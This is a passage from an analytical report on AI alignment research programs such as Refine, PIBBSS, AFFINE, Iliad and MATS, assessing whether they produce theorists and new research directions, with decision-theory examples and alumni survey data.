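In early 2026, however, he returned to a problem much closer to agent foundations. His *Operationalizing FDT* tries to make functional decision theory more precise. In one example, a predictor will save a stranded traveller only if it foresees that the traveller will pay afterwards. Being saved is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. If the traveller treats "does my algorithm pay?" as the thing it is deciding, paying is worth 1,000 − 1 = 999 and refusing 0, so it pays. The difficulty is defining what it means to set the answer to such a question, a problem closely related to the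 meaning of "if I took the ten" in the two-bills example. There is no public sign that this work grew out of the direction he began in June 2023, and he was already asking about decision theory that May.

Gillen has stayed closest to what the team was doing. In his profile, *Jeremy Gillen*, he describes his work as mostly "vaguely agent foundations" and says he is doing independent research on ontology identification, the problem of finding, within an AI's picture of the world, the things that people care about. This is closely related to the problem that led him to the Bayes net. But he had published a post on it, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, in August 2022, nine months before he joined the team. So his interest in the problem did not come from Soares, though Soares may have improved his work on it.

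### Better understanding, but no new theory

The year's clearest results were in understanding, the first of the three abilities that arguments about training tend to confuse. Barnett had learned to predict Soares's objections. Kwa now found Soares's original post on the sharp left turn perfectly natural, but he was less than 80 percent confident that it was basically true. He had learned the view without simply adopting it. These are the members' own judgments, and Kwa warned that the whole field had gained more concrete research directions over the same period. Even a student who can predict a mentor's objections may be unable to notice a difficulty that the mentor has missed.

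There is much less evidence of contribution. The team never wrote its paper on the sharp left turn, and Kwa said it had produced no impressive research. The members' later work may have benefited from what they learned, but most of it is in other areas. The candidates for origination were Hebbar's direction from June 2023 and two research problems from the project's last weeks that Gillen still found promising. Both men were still exploring these ideas when they wrote, so it was too early for anyone else to have built on them.

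Kwa's experience could support Yudkowsky's pessimism. After 200 hours of conversation, Kwa had not learned to find the conflict that starts an investigation, which is close to the ability Yudkowsky says he cannot teach. But this is weak evidence about good mentoring, because the mentor had little hope for the project, withheld most of his own models and saw his students every six weeks. The students were also beginners with a year to learn, while the mathematicians in Waldinger's study had about seven years with their professors.

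The timing is somewhat encouraging for people who think mentoring can work. Hebbar's direction, Barnett's step change and the teaching Gillen valued most all date from the last few months, when the members finally knew what Soares wanted and he was correcting their research methods. The teaching may have improved, or the members may simply have had more practice by then. The project ended in August or September 2023, so the effect of another year of such teaching is unknown.

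## Programs that set out to produce new research directions

Soares's students spent much of their year trying to learn how one researcher thinks. Adam Shimi, who worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, doubted that such apprenticeships could give the field many new ideas. He thought newcomers who learn alignment from an established researcher absorb that person's way of dividing up the problem and then struggle to explore anything very different. In 2022 he opened Refine, an incubator without assigned supervisors. PIBBSS, which began that summer, paired alignment mentors with scholars from other fields. AFFINE followed in 2026 with a seminar in which participants mostly taught one another.

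| Program | Length | Participants | Guidance | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | three months | 5 | Shimi | a new research idea worth funding |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 12 weeks | 20 | 14 alignment mentors | a research project |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | three months | 18 | 11 alignment mentors | a project, three reports and a talk |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | three months | 12 | alignment mentors | a project, reports and a talk |
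| AFFINE, 2026 | one month | 30 | other participants, plus 19 mentors | none |

### Refine's search for different agendas

In explaining the design for Conjecture, Shimi argued that no existing approach looked likely to solve alignment by itself. He also thought that important discoveries in difficult sciences have often come from combining what many partial and mistaken approaches revealed, and seldom from a lone genius. He concluded that the field needed more conceptual researchers who differed from one another.

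Besides the influence of mentors, Shimi saw two other obstacles. First, newcomers assumed that they had to know all the existing literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. He considered a few key ideas more important than the whole literature, and said a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics. Second, people who started alone got almost no feedback, because most feedback comes from researchers they don't yet know.

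This view of the entry requirements is far more relaxed than Wentworth's, although Shimi hoped to produce more researchers like Wentworth. His other examples in Conjecture's call for applicants were Christiano, Hubinger, Kosoy and Steve Byrnes. He thought they could all work with their confusion instead of hiding it behind premature formal definitions, and that they kept trying new angles on a problem until they made progress. He wanted applicants with the same persistence and interests outside alignment. The call includes a story about a professional juggler who took his best moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punching machine, and said other jugglers could copy the moves but not the inspiration.

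Shimi chose five people after a written application and a work task: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two of them already had close contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the program. The call for applications had offered travel, housing and about $3,000 a month.

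Refine's plan began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can know anything about a problem like alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant would develop an idea and discuss it with Shimi, looking for its assumptions, where it failed, and anything interesting in the failure. If they saw no clear way to extend the idea, the participant would write it up and start on something else. Otherwise, the participant would explore the questions raised in the discussion. Refine also held regular blog post days, which pushed participants to seek outside reactions, though in September Shimi still mainly wanted new ideas and left clear presentation for October.

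LessWrong's *Refine*, a list of posts from the program, covers a range of topics. Bricman wrote about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, and Chin wrote about treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem. Chin also published *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time* within the first two weeks.

In November 2022, Shimi assessed the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing research ideas of their own, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing their own idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping other people enter and work in the field, and a fifth felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored the program 0 out of 5 when judging it only by the goal of creating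 researchers with radically different agendas.

Shimi was happier with the other results. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although some of the five had worked on it before and he also heard negative opinions. The group published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Refine apparently did well at helping participants understand the problem, and Shimi expected most or all of them to contribute something, but the program had failed to produce new research directions by the time it ended.

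### Why Shimi thought it failed

Shimi gave three explanations, all of which came down to not having pursued the program's goal hard enough. He had advertised on websites and chat servers used by effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong, which was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist, so the applicants resembled one another in many ways.

He also thought he should have selected harder for participants who wanted to start conceptual research as soon as possible, put up with the emotional and material difficulties of independent work, generated their own ideas, and made mistakes and learned from them. Most of the five did well on these traits overall, but each needed to improve on at least one.

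His last explanation was the program's content. He had mostly discussed two of his own frameworks with the participants and given them feedback. He now thought they should have begun with explicit exercises, attempts to find flaws in models of alignment, and a brief overview of existing research. With that background, they could have explained their ideas in terms he recognised, and he would have spent less effort translating.

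Better recruitment and selection would make Refine depend more on finding people who already had most of what they needed, while improving the content would test whether teaching helps. Shimi ran only one cohort and made none of these changes, so he could not tell which mattered most. A tour of existing research and a shared vocabulary would have made feedback easier, but they would also have given newcomers more of the field's assumptions, which Refine was meant to avoid.

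By then Shimi doubted the goal of creating new researchers with new directions. It seemed to him to leave the main question, what actually needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. That might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own, but his team at Conjecture was working on the question directly. He also considered himself a worse field-builder than nearly all the others he knew, and MATS was expanding its conceptual research and seemed willing to take up some of Refine's ideas. He therefore planned no more cohorts. These reasons are mostly about how Shimi should spend his time, so the closure is weak evidence about whether a second attempt would have worked.

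### What Refine's participants started later

Shimi scored the program within weeks of its end, too early to know which ideas would last. At least two of the five have since helped start something that other people worked on.

Leake's *Orthogonal* announced a European nonprofit of the same name for research in agent foundations. Orthogonal's stated approach is to first write down a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then design an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. Leake's candidate for the goal, QACI, starts with a person who once received a question on a computer and wrote an answer. It defines the AI's goal in terms of what that person would have answered if the question had been a different one. This hypothetical answer can be a request to run the process again with new inputs, so the hypothetical person can think for many rounds.

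*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a scheme that is meant to spare researchers from choosing a decision theory or solving embedded agency themselves, because the imagined person could do it. This would let them avoid problems like the one with the two bills. But the scheme needs an exact definition of "what the person would have answered", which is itself a statement about something that did not happen.

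Leake and Julia Persson worked out most of the critical details mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. Persson's contribution shows that someone other than Leake could work within the direction. It is fairly weak evidence that Leake originated a new research direction, because Persson did the work at Orthogonal, which Leake had founded. A direction that outside researchers chose to pursue would be a clearer case.

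Developmental interpretability comes closer to that. In July 2023, about nine months after Refine ended, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed studying how structure forms inside a neural network while it trains. The proposal draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. In simplified form, the theory gives each region of possible solutions a score,

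F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error on them, and λ measures how complex the solutions in that region are. Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs all possible solutions by how well they fit the evidence, favours the region with the lowest F.

Suppose one region has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With a small set of examples, the simpler region scores better. Beyond about 43,000 examples, the difference in error outweighs the difference in complexity, and the learner switches to the more accurate region. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for similar abrupt changes in real networks, hoping that they mark the moments when a network acquires a new ability or way of working.

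Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists papers by several groups, including some by people other than the original four authors, such as Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago. Some of the listed papers may not derive from the 2023 proposal, because the heading also covers learning dynamics in general. Still, developmental interpretability probably meets the standard for origination, with credit shared among four people.

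Refine's share of the credit is less clear. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote a post about what had helped him write more during the program, so the program may have made him more productive. But the central mathematics came from Watanabe, and his coauthor Daniel Murfet had his own career as a mathematician. The proposal also combines theory with experiments on real networks, so it differs from the work of an agent foundations theorist.

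### PIBBSS and researchers from other fields

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence. Its founders reasoned that researchers in other sciences already understand a good deal about intelligent and complex behaviour, for example in brains, ecosystems and economies. Scholars from those fields might bring concepts that alignment lacks, provided they keep in mind how an AI differs from an animal or a market. Shimi wanted his participants to leave with an agenda. PIBBSS had broader aims, including attracting talent and building connections between fields, so the number of new agendas only partly measures its success.

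According to PIBBSS, its 20 fellows in 2022 included about five philosophers, four people from neuroscience and cognitive science, and four from physics and complex systems. Most had graduate-level research experience. They spent six weeks in a reading group about AI risk before the program, then worked on a project with an alignment mentor for 12 weeks, for which they were paid $3,000 a month. They also had weekly check-ins, a talk roughly every two weeks, and two retreats.

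The organisers judged that at least six to ten of the fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Their examples were a study of how brains shape their own rewards, an account of goal-directed behaviour using the mathematics of dynamical systems, and an investigation of how easily future AI systems could corrupt people's minds. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The program also led to three to five long-term collaborations.

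The main failure was that fellows shared too little of this progress with others during the program. Several had obligations to universities or employers. The organisers suspected that academic habits also led fellows to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts, so other researchers could not criticise the ideas early. Fellows who tried to apply biology to current machine learning also needed new vocabulary to connect the two subjects, and PIBBSS had not taught them enough machine learning to develop it.

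PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024) describes several changes for the 18 fellows of 2023. They lived and worked together in Prague for the second half of the program. Each wrote three reports on their goal, plan and progress, including a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that their project had failed and asked why. They presented their work at a closing symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The typical fellow had a doctorate or was finishing one, and had about three more years of research experience than the typical fellow of 2022. The organisers were considerably more excited about the results than the year before.

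One project, by Martín Soto, was in updateless decision theory. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks an agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it foresees that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars

on average. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, so it is tempted to refuse. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned the result.

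The problem becomes harder if the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. The agent could in principle work this out before anyone asks it for money, so it has to choose which calculations to ignore. Soto looked for an algorithm that would do this well. He found one that has many of the properties he wanted but lacks some important ones, and he studied which properties conflict. This is a real contribution to agent foundations, but others had started updateless decision theory years earlier.

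Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, may have come closer to starting a new research direction. He proposed using tort law, the law of liability for harm, to make AI developers pay for the catastrophic risks they create, including risks too large to insure. Strict liability would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, and punitive damages would let courts charge them for dangers that had not yet led to a disaster. PIBBSS counts helping Weil move into work on AI risk among its successes. But his proposal is not a theory of alignment, because it is about how governments and courts should treat AI companies.

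Some of the other projects were closer to agent foundations. Aysja Johnson asked whether agents prefer certain abstractions because they use less energy, and how science might come to understand life and agency. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can change their own goals. One mentor said there was a 20 percent chance that a fellow would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die".

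By 2024 the program had moved closer to established research. PIBBSS reports that its 12 fellows were even more senior than before, produced more publishable work, and did more with existing AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a neural network's internal activity into separate features. He found that features, which are commonly assumed to be independent, tend to appear together in patterns. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked out further terms in the formula for F from singular learning theory. His work helps show that developmental interpretability could attract outsiders, and he planned to keep working with its researchers.

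Six of eight mentors rated that year's outcomes at 7 out of 10 or better, and one praised a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability. Such a paper would be a good result for most fellowships, but it contributes to an existing subject rather than starting a new research direction. The organisers planned to seek a better balance between technical and theoretical work the next year.

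PIBBSS filled 50 places across the three years, and its reports do not identify a fellow whose new theory of alignment had become a direction for others. Like Refine's report, they were published too soon to settle the matter. The funder who explains a $25,000 grant in *Why I funded PIBBSS* expected this kind of record, viewing the program as mainly a way to support "blue sky" research, some of which is unlikely to pay off but could be critical if more conventional approaches fail. A program like that might need many more than 50 fellows before anyone could tell whether it was poorly conceived or just unlucky.

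### AFFINE's month without output

AFFINE's organisers think programs that demand results within months cause part of the problem. They argue that in a field without agreed concepts, the only predictable way to produce something quickly is to adopt a framework too early and work inside it. PIBBSS partly fits this description. It asked for more output after 2022 and got it, and its fellows then worked more with existing AI systems. The fellows were also more senior, which could explain some of this.

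The organisers also argue from AI progress that the most useful skill to train is understanding alignment well enough to find the right questions and state them clearly. AI systems are improving fastest at precisely stated problems whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and technical mathematics. Demski told the organisers that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8 he could keep making progress in a way he could not before, and they found Fable, a later Claude model, much better still at mathematical research. They expect people to hand over more and more alignment research to such systems. But it is hard to judge intellectual work that one could not do oneself, and the organisers expect AI to be worse at problems that nobody has yet stated properly. Progress would then depend on people who can work out what to ask.

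The premise about mathematics and programming is sound. It also makes a good question more valuable, because whoever asks it can now get much of the technical work done quickly. AFFINE's expectation about vague problems is less certain, since AI could later improve at those too. The argument establishes that the skill is valuable, which Yudkowsky would readily agree with, but it doesn't show that anybody can train it.

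The seminar brought thirty people together for a month. Most had a substantial background in science or mathematics, but their knowledge of alignment varied a lot. Mentors gave talks and workshops and met participants individually. The organisers also built an app where participants could find reading material, offer to explain topics, and book sessions with one another. They say participants learned mostly from each other. They consider teaching especially useful because a person has to reorganise an idea to explain it.

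The organisers told the participants that nobody would judge them on their output. The participants did not believe this, so they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and produce that. It finally helped when the organisers said outright that the participants were there for ambitious theory, not for experiments or anything they could get far with in a month. Soares's team had similarly made its best progress once the members knew what he wanted from them.

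A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there.

These scores show that participants enjoyed the month and thought it had helped them, but they are not evidence of original work. All five of Refine's participants would have highly recommended the program, yet its own director scored it at zero. Participants can judge whether a month was stimulating, but they cannot know so soon whether an idea from it is good or whether anyone will build on it. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people who spent the month elsewhere. AFFINE's organisers do not rely on the numbers, and say that staring at them is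 a way of fooling oneself. They would prefer to measure how freely people thought but admit they can't, and the best sign they could offer was how often participants filled the whiteboards.

The organisers plan to begin future seminars with the hard problems and the obvious gaps in existing models, then leave more unscheduled time. They want to add workshops on the Builder/Breaker game and give each participant a regular mentor. They also intend to keep inviting people who work on governance and public communication. They initially thought it was a mistake that several such people had come to the first seminar, but these participants reported finding it much more useful than events about governance. That is a good reason to invite them again, although it has little to do with producing theorists.

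### Dovetail and Iliad

Dovetail and Iliad both want better foundations for alignment, but their programs start from mathematics and rely more on experienced researchers. *Our research agenda*, from Dovetail, aims to help form a paradigm for agent foundations. Dovetail's leader, Altair, has been a fellow at MIRI and a participant in MATS. In a report for Dovetail on an earlier fellowship, he wrote that he wanted to mentor people and to recruit them to help with parts of his own research agenda. After about three months, the fellowship had gone well enough that he extended it by another four.

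In 2025, Dovetail used a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to offer ten-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics that could lead to a full-time year. It planned for roughly four to six members besides its two leaders, and enthusiastic undergraduates could apply.

The projects have mostly extended or organised existing results. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, gave a talk for Dovetail about a published theorem that, roughly, an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Cifuentes extended the theorem to more realistic cases, in which agents sometimes choose at random or can only partly observe their environment. Another fellow, according to his project page for Dovetail, was writing a digest of results about when a reward function can represent a set of preferences, and hoped to formalise some of them in Lean,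 a language in which a computer can check proofs. Work like this can be valuable, and may even be what a new field most needs, but it contributes to existing research directions.

Iliad, the organisation behind the theory conferences described earlier, has moved in the same direction. PIBBSS and Iliad's *Research Residency 2026* was a six-week pilot program for people who wanted to bring mathematics to alignment. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, residents were to develop a research proposal and receive a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. The organisers hoped that residents would then win funding to start new research groups or to support other projects. Iliad replaced the residency with a taught course, the Intensive, and a mentored research fellowship, neither of which requires participants to found anything.

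The Intensive normally lasts four weeks and has 20 modules, one a day, with about six and a half hours of learning each day. Participants study subjects such as learning theory, agent foundations and interpretability, with more mathematics and less coding than in ARENA, a better-known course for alignment engineers. Iliad has published the course materials, so people can use them without attending. The course should help participants understand these subjects, but it cannot give them much practice at finding a problem because the exercises are already chosen.

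Iliad admits applicants mainly for their mathematical ability, and said it would select for its later 2026 programs by "estimated mathematical strength". This is close to Wentworth's idea of a suitable recruit, though Iliad applies it less strictly. An Iliad organiser told one person who asked that a physics degree and some courses in proofs would be enough, and joked that Claude could fill in the rest. If AFFINE is right about AI, Iliad is selecting for a skill that AI increasingly supplies.

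The best participants in the Intensive can go on to the fellowship, where they spend about three months on a project with a mentor. Besides a cohort due to finish on December 4, Iliad (2026) announced three more cohorts starting in October, November and December, in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. It explained that people should enter the field quickly because very capable AI may arrive soon. Iliad has expanded before there has been time to see what its first fellows do.

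### Mentors, outsiders and time

None of these programs shows what peers can do without experienced people. Refine had no assigned supervisors, but every participant worked closely with Shimi. He hoped that a generalist could help people without imposing an agenda, but this required the translation he complained about. AFFINE had 19 mentors for 30 participants, though some mentors came only briefly, and its organisers want to give mentors a larger role next time. They are probably right that peers can do much of the explaining, but somebody still has to notice when a whole group has accepted the same bad assumption.

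PIBBSS let a handful of its 2023 fellows work without a mentor and thought this had gone well. But it had set a high bar for them, requiring an exciting proposal and evidence that the fellow could work independently. A good result from these fellows shows that some people don't need a mentor, which is useful when mentors are scarce, but not that the other fellows would have managed without one or that mentors had been holding anyone back. One mentor of an independent-minded fellow that year said that in most of their meetings, the fellow reported new findings and the mentor told him to continue. Such mentorship takes little effort and seems unlikely to impose many assumptions on the fellow.

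The case for outsiders is stronger. A PIBBSS mentor reported learning from a fellow two theorems about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. The mathematics of developmental interpretability came from statistics, and it took people who knew alignment to see a use for it. This is consistent with the finding by Liénard and colleagues that researchers who combined the ideas of two mentors tended to do better. But outsiders need a lot of preparation and often keep the incentives of their old profession. They are also hard to recruit from the fields furthest from AI. Even PIBBSS, which looked for them, attracted few political theorists or legal scholars in its first year.

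The clearest weakness of these programs is that they are short. Refine gave people three months to understand the problem, find an original approach and show that it was worth funding, and one of the five participants was still developing a research idea when the program ended. Most of the organisers have since looked for ways to keep people longer. PIBBSS began hosting full-time research affiliates in January 2024, and AFFINE is planning a fellowship for longer periods of thinking. Dovetail's fellowship, which can last a year, comes closest to the one to four years of paid investigation that Benson-Tilsen suggested, but its fellows spend much of that time on questions that other people have already asked.

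## Where alumni of the large programs went, and why

The programs in the previous section were small, so chance might explain why so few of their participants started new theories. MATS is much larger. When it recruited for summer 2026, it counted 446 fellows over four years, who had worked with more than 100 mentors and co-authored over 150 papers. If original theorists are rare even among this many people, either most newcomers lack the ability or there are too few positions for those who have it. Better recruitment and teaching might help if ability is lacking, but if positions are scarce, the field mainly needs to pay people for longer.

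### What MATS alumni do

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them, or 46 percent, replied. According to MATS, 49 percent of the respondents had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. One person worked on making AI more capable. About two-thirds had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

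MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. The results appear in an unsigned MATS review of how it selects fellows, dated May 10 in MATS (2026). Participation was voluntary, and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, according to the review. The breakdown by cohort covers 106 of the 123 respondents. Cohorts ending in ".1" are extensions, in which some fellows continue their research after the main program.

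| Latest cohort | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference | Funding since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 36% | 45% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 13% | 20% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 22% |

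The most recent cohorts have published less, but they have also had less time, and groups of four or six people are too small to support much of a conclusion. The employment figures in the same analysis look wrong. MATS lists all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 as working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, but their main program had ended only in late August and most must still have been at MATS. MATS gives more believable figures in a recruitment notice, which says that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded active AI safety startups.

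In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by getting them a reference from their mentor. According to the analysis, connections and credentials mattered more than skills. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three together came up more than twice as often. MATS therefore seems to have been at least partly a way for many fellows to get noticed.

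### How many of them work on theory

Neither survey counts the alumni who work on theory or agent foundations, so they can't show whether that share has changed since the alumni entered the programs. They also don't group alumni by mentor, so they don't show what happened to the people who worked with Wentworth, Kosoy or Demski.

In 2024, one person who answered was doing "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent foundations team. Another said they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations even without MATS. A third considered theory necessary but was first working on how to break neural networks into parts, in the hope that interpretability could then start properly, followed by agent foundations and finally alignment. The MATS alumni on Soares's team mostly moved away from theory too.

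MATS does have some claim to one new research direction, developmental interpretability. Jesse Hoogland, the first author of the proposal for it, thinks something like it would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Refine also has some claim to the proposal, through Gietelink Oldenziel, so adding up each program's successes would count it twice. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he runs, would not exist without MATS, though founding an organisation doesn't show that someone has originated a theory.

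The fellows' projects give a rough idea of how many worked on theory during the program. MATS found that 52 percent of presentations in the winter of 2023–24 involved interpretability. MATS (2025) listed nine of the 98 fellows from the summer of 2025 under "Agency", the group closest to agent foundations, and only some of their projects were theoretical. Su Lee worked on the mathematics of a theory of agency that would apply at any scale, from the parts of a mind to groups of agents. Tom Ringstrom studied how an agent could plan by rules other than maximising expected value. Others in the group experimented with language models, for instance by measuring how stronger models negotiate with weaker ones. Wentworth, Kosoy and Demski were not among the group's mentors.

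MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows how far applicants interested in theory got for the summer of 2026. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some are counted in more than one row.

| Track chosen | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

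Mentors ranked 33 percent of the theory applicants who reached them, compared with 23 percent of the empirical ones. But only 48 percent of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73 percent of the ranked empirical ones. Ranked applicants who got no offer all went on the waiting list, so theory applicants made up 39 of the 63 people on it, although they were less than a third of all applicants.

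This looks more like a shortage of places than of acceptable applicants. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of these people may have been competing for empirical projects, and MATS's theory track is broader than agent foundations. Mentors were also choosing people for a twelve-week program, which requires much less than starting a new theory.

MATS's data also suggest that applications are a poor guide to who will do well. Information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. CodeSignal, a timed programming test that a few interviewees in 2024 had thought could identify Connectors, helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Mentors rate only the people admitted, which makes any relationship between applications and ratings harder to detect. Still, MATS has little reason to be confident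 that the people on its waiting list are worse than the people it took.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts participants into teams that each work on a project. A public list of outputs from its first nine camps includes papers, posts and software but not participants' careers, so it can't show how many became theorists.

Some of the early projects were close to agent foundations. At the first camp, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse began a paper on reinforcement learning in environments that can respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions, as the predictor in the coin-toss problem does. The paper received a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. A team at the fifth camp wrote a widely noticed paper on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation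 but pursues the wrong goal. At the sixth camp, Lucius Bushnaq and his teammates used Wentworth's idea of selection theorems to ask why trained and evolved systems divide into modules. By the ninth camp, most of the listed projects were about language models or policy.

These are real contributions, and the paper on goal misgeneralization experimentally supported the concern that Hubinger and his coauthors had raised in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The camp's share of the credit is harder to judge. Adam Shimi worked on goal-directedness at the fourth camp, but Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, thought he would probably have written about as much without it. Shimi later founded Refine, Linsefors took part in it, and Peter Barnett went from the fifth camp to Soares's team. The people most interested in theory tend to go through several programs, so it is hard to tell which of them,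 if any, was responsible for their work.

### Why Alice leaves and Bob stays

Wentworth thinks the field would drift away from hard problems even if everyone in it acted sensibly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines a newcomer, Alice, who has just finished a computer science degree at a middling university. She joins a program such as MATS or gets a small grant, and spends a few months on ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. She comes to understand much better why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance.

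Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. He gets some results in toy settings and feels he is making progress, so he keeps going, and funders keep paying him. They can easily see his results but can hardly measure whether those results make anyone safer.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after six months 10 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second have something to show. If only those people get more funding, 5 remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. Nearly nine in ten of those remaining now work on easy problems, although no one changed their mind about what to work on. A theorist who needed three years to produce something to show would have to get through six such reviews.

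In this model, Alice leaves the field whether she would have made no progress or had an important idea in her third year. So a lack of theorists among MATS alumni is poor evidence that few of them could have become theorists. But Wentworth himself thinks ability is the main problem, because most newcomers fall short of the technical level he considers necessary.

Wentworth also thinks that individual newcomers turn away from hard problems. His imaginary researcher, Carol, may add an assumption that makes a problem easier and say that the problem would be impossible otherwise. She may say that solving the easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help align the next AI systems, which can solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her act as though it is.

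Readers disagreed about how often this happens. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one doubted that it happens and pointed out that people get credit for describing important new difficulties. Another replied that researchers had been more open about it five years earlier, when they would say that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. Someone who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years thought that the vast majority did comfortable work with visible results, that few looked directly at the hard problems, and that fewer still tried to do anything about them.

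These are impressions, and the theory is hard to test because almost any reason for working on something easier could count as a rationalisation. The MATS alum who wanted to understand neural networks before working on agent foundations might be avoiding the harder problem, like Carol, or be right about the order. Wentworth also cites Arnold's exercise with *Baba Is You*, but it shows only that people do this with puzzles.

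AI companies may also favour convenient views. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company hearing from two safety thinkers. One says alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing to build AGI, while the other's views could, with some effort, justify racing. The company officially adopts a version of the second thinker's views and keeps racing. A commenter who had received support from MIRI added that its decline had also put people off theory. When MIRI all but declared defeat, the commenter said, many concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed.

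### What employers and funders wanted

MATS's interviews in early 2024 support the view that there were few places for theorists. yams and colleagues ranked what different employers needed. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted Iterators, the fast experimentalists, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators most, followed by machine-learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 staff mainly wanted Amplifiers, who are best at managing and communicating but have enough technical knowledge to be useful. Connectors, the conceptual thinkers, appeared only in the ranking for independent research, where they came second to Iterators.

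Small organisations didn't want more Connectors because most had grown up around one Connector's vision and needed people to carry it out. When asked about hiring another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people had bad ones. Several growing organisations thought that people with a strong research vision were often less willing to compromise. Academics valued Connectors somewhat more than the AI companies or small organisations did.

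Funders of independent research said they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals within a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the jobs and funding available. Since most Connectors can also run experiments, a pure theorist would presumably have found it even harder to get hired.

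The lack of vacancies for originators at existing employers is weak evidence that the field has enough people with new ideas. An employer may need few originators in the same way that a company needs only one chief executive, which does not tell us how many new companies would be worth starting. The funders' answer is harder to discount, because funders do decide which new directions get started. It could mean that most proposals for new agendas were bad, or that the funders could not tell which ones were good.

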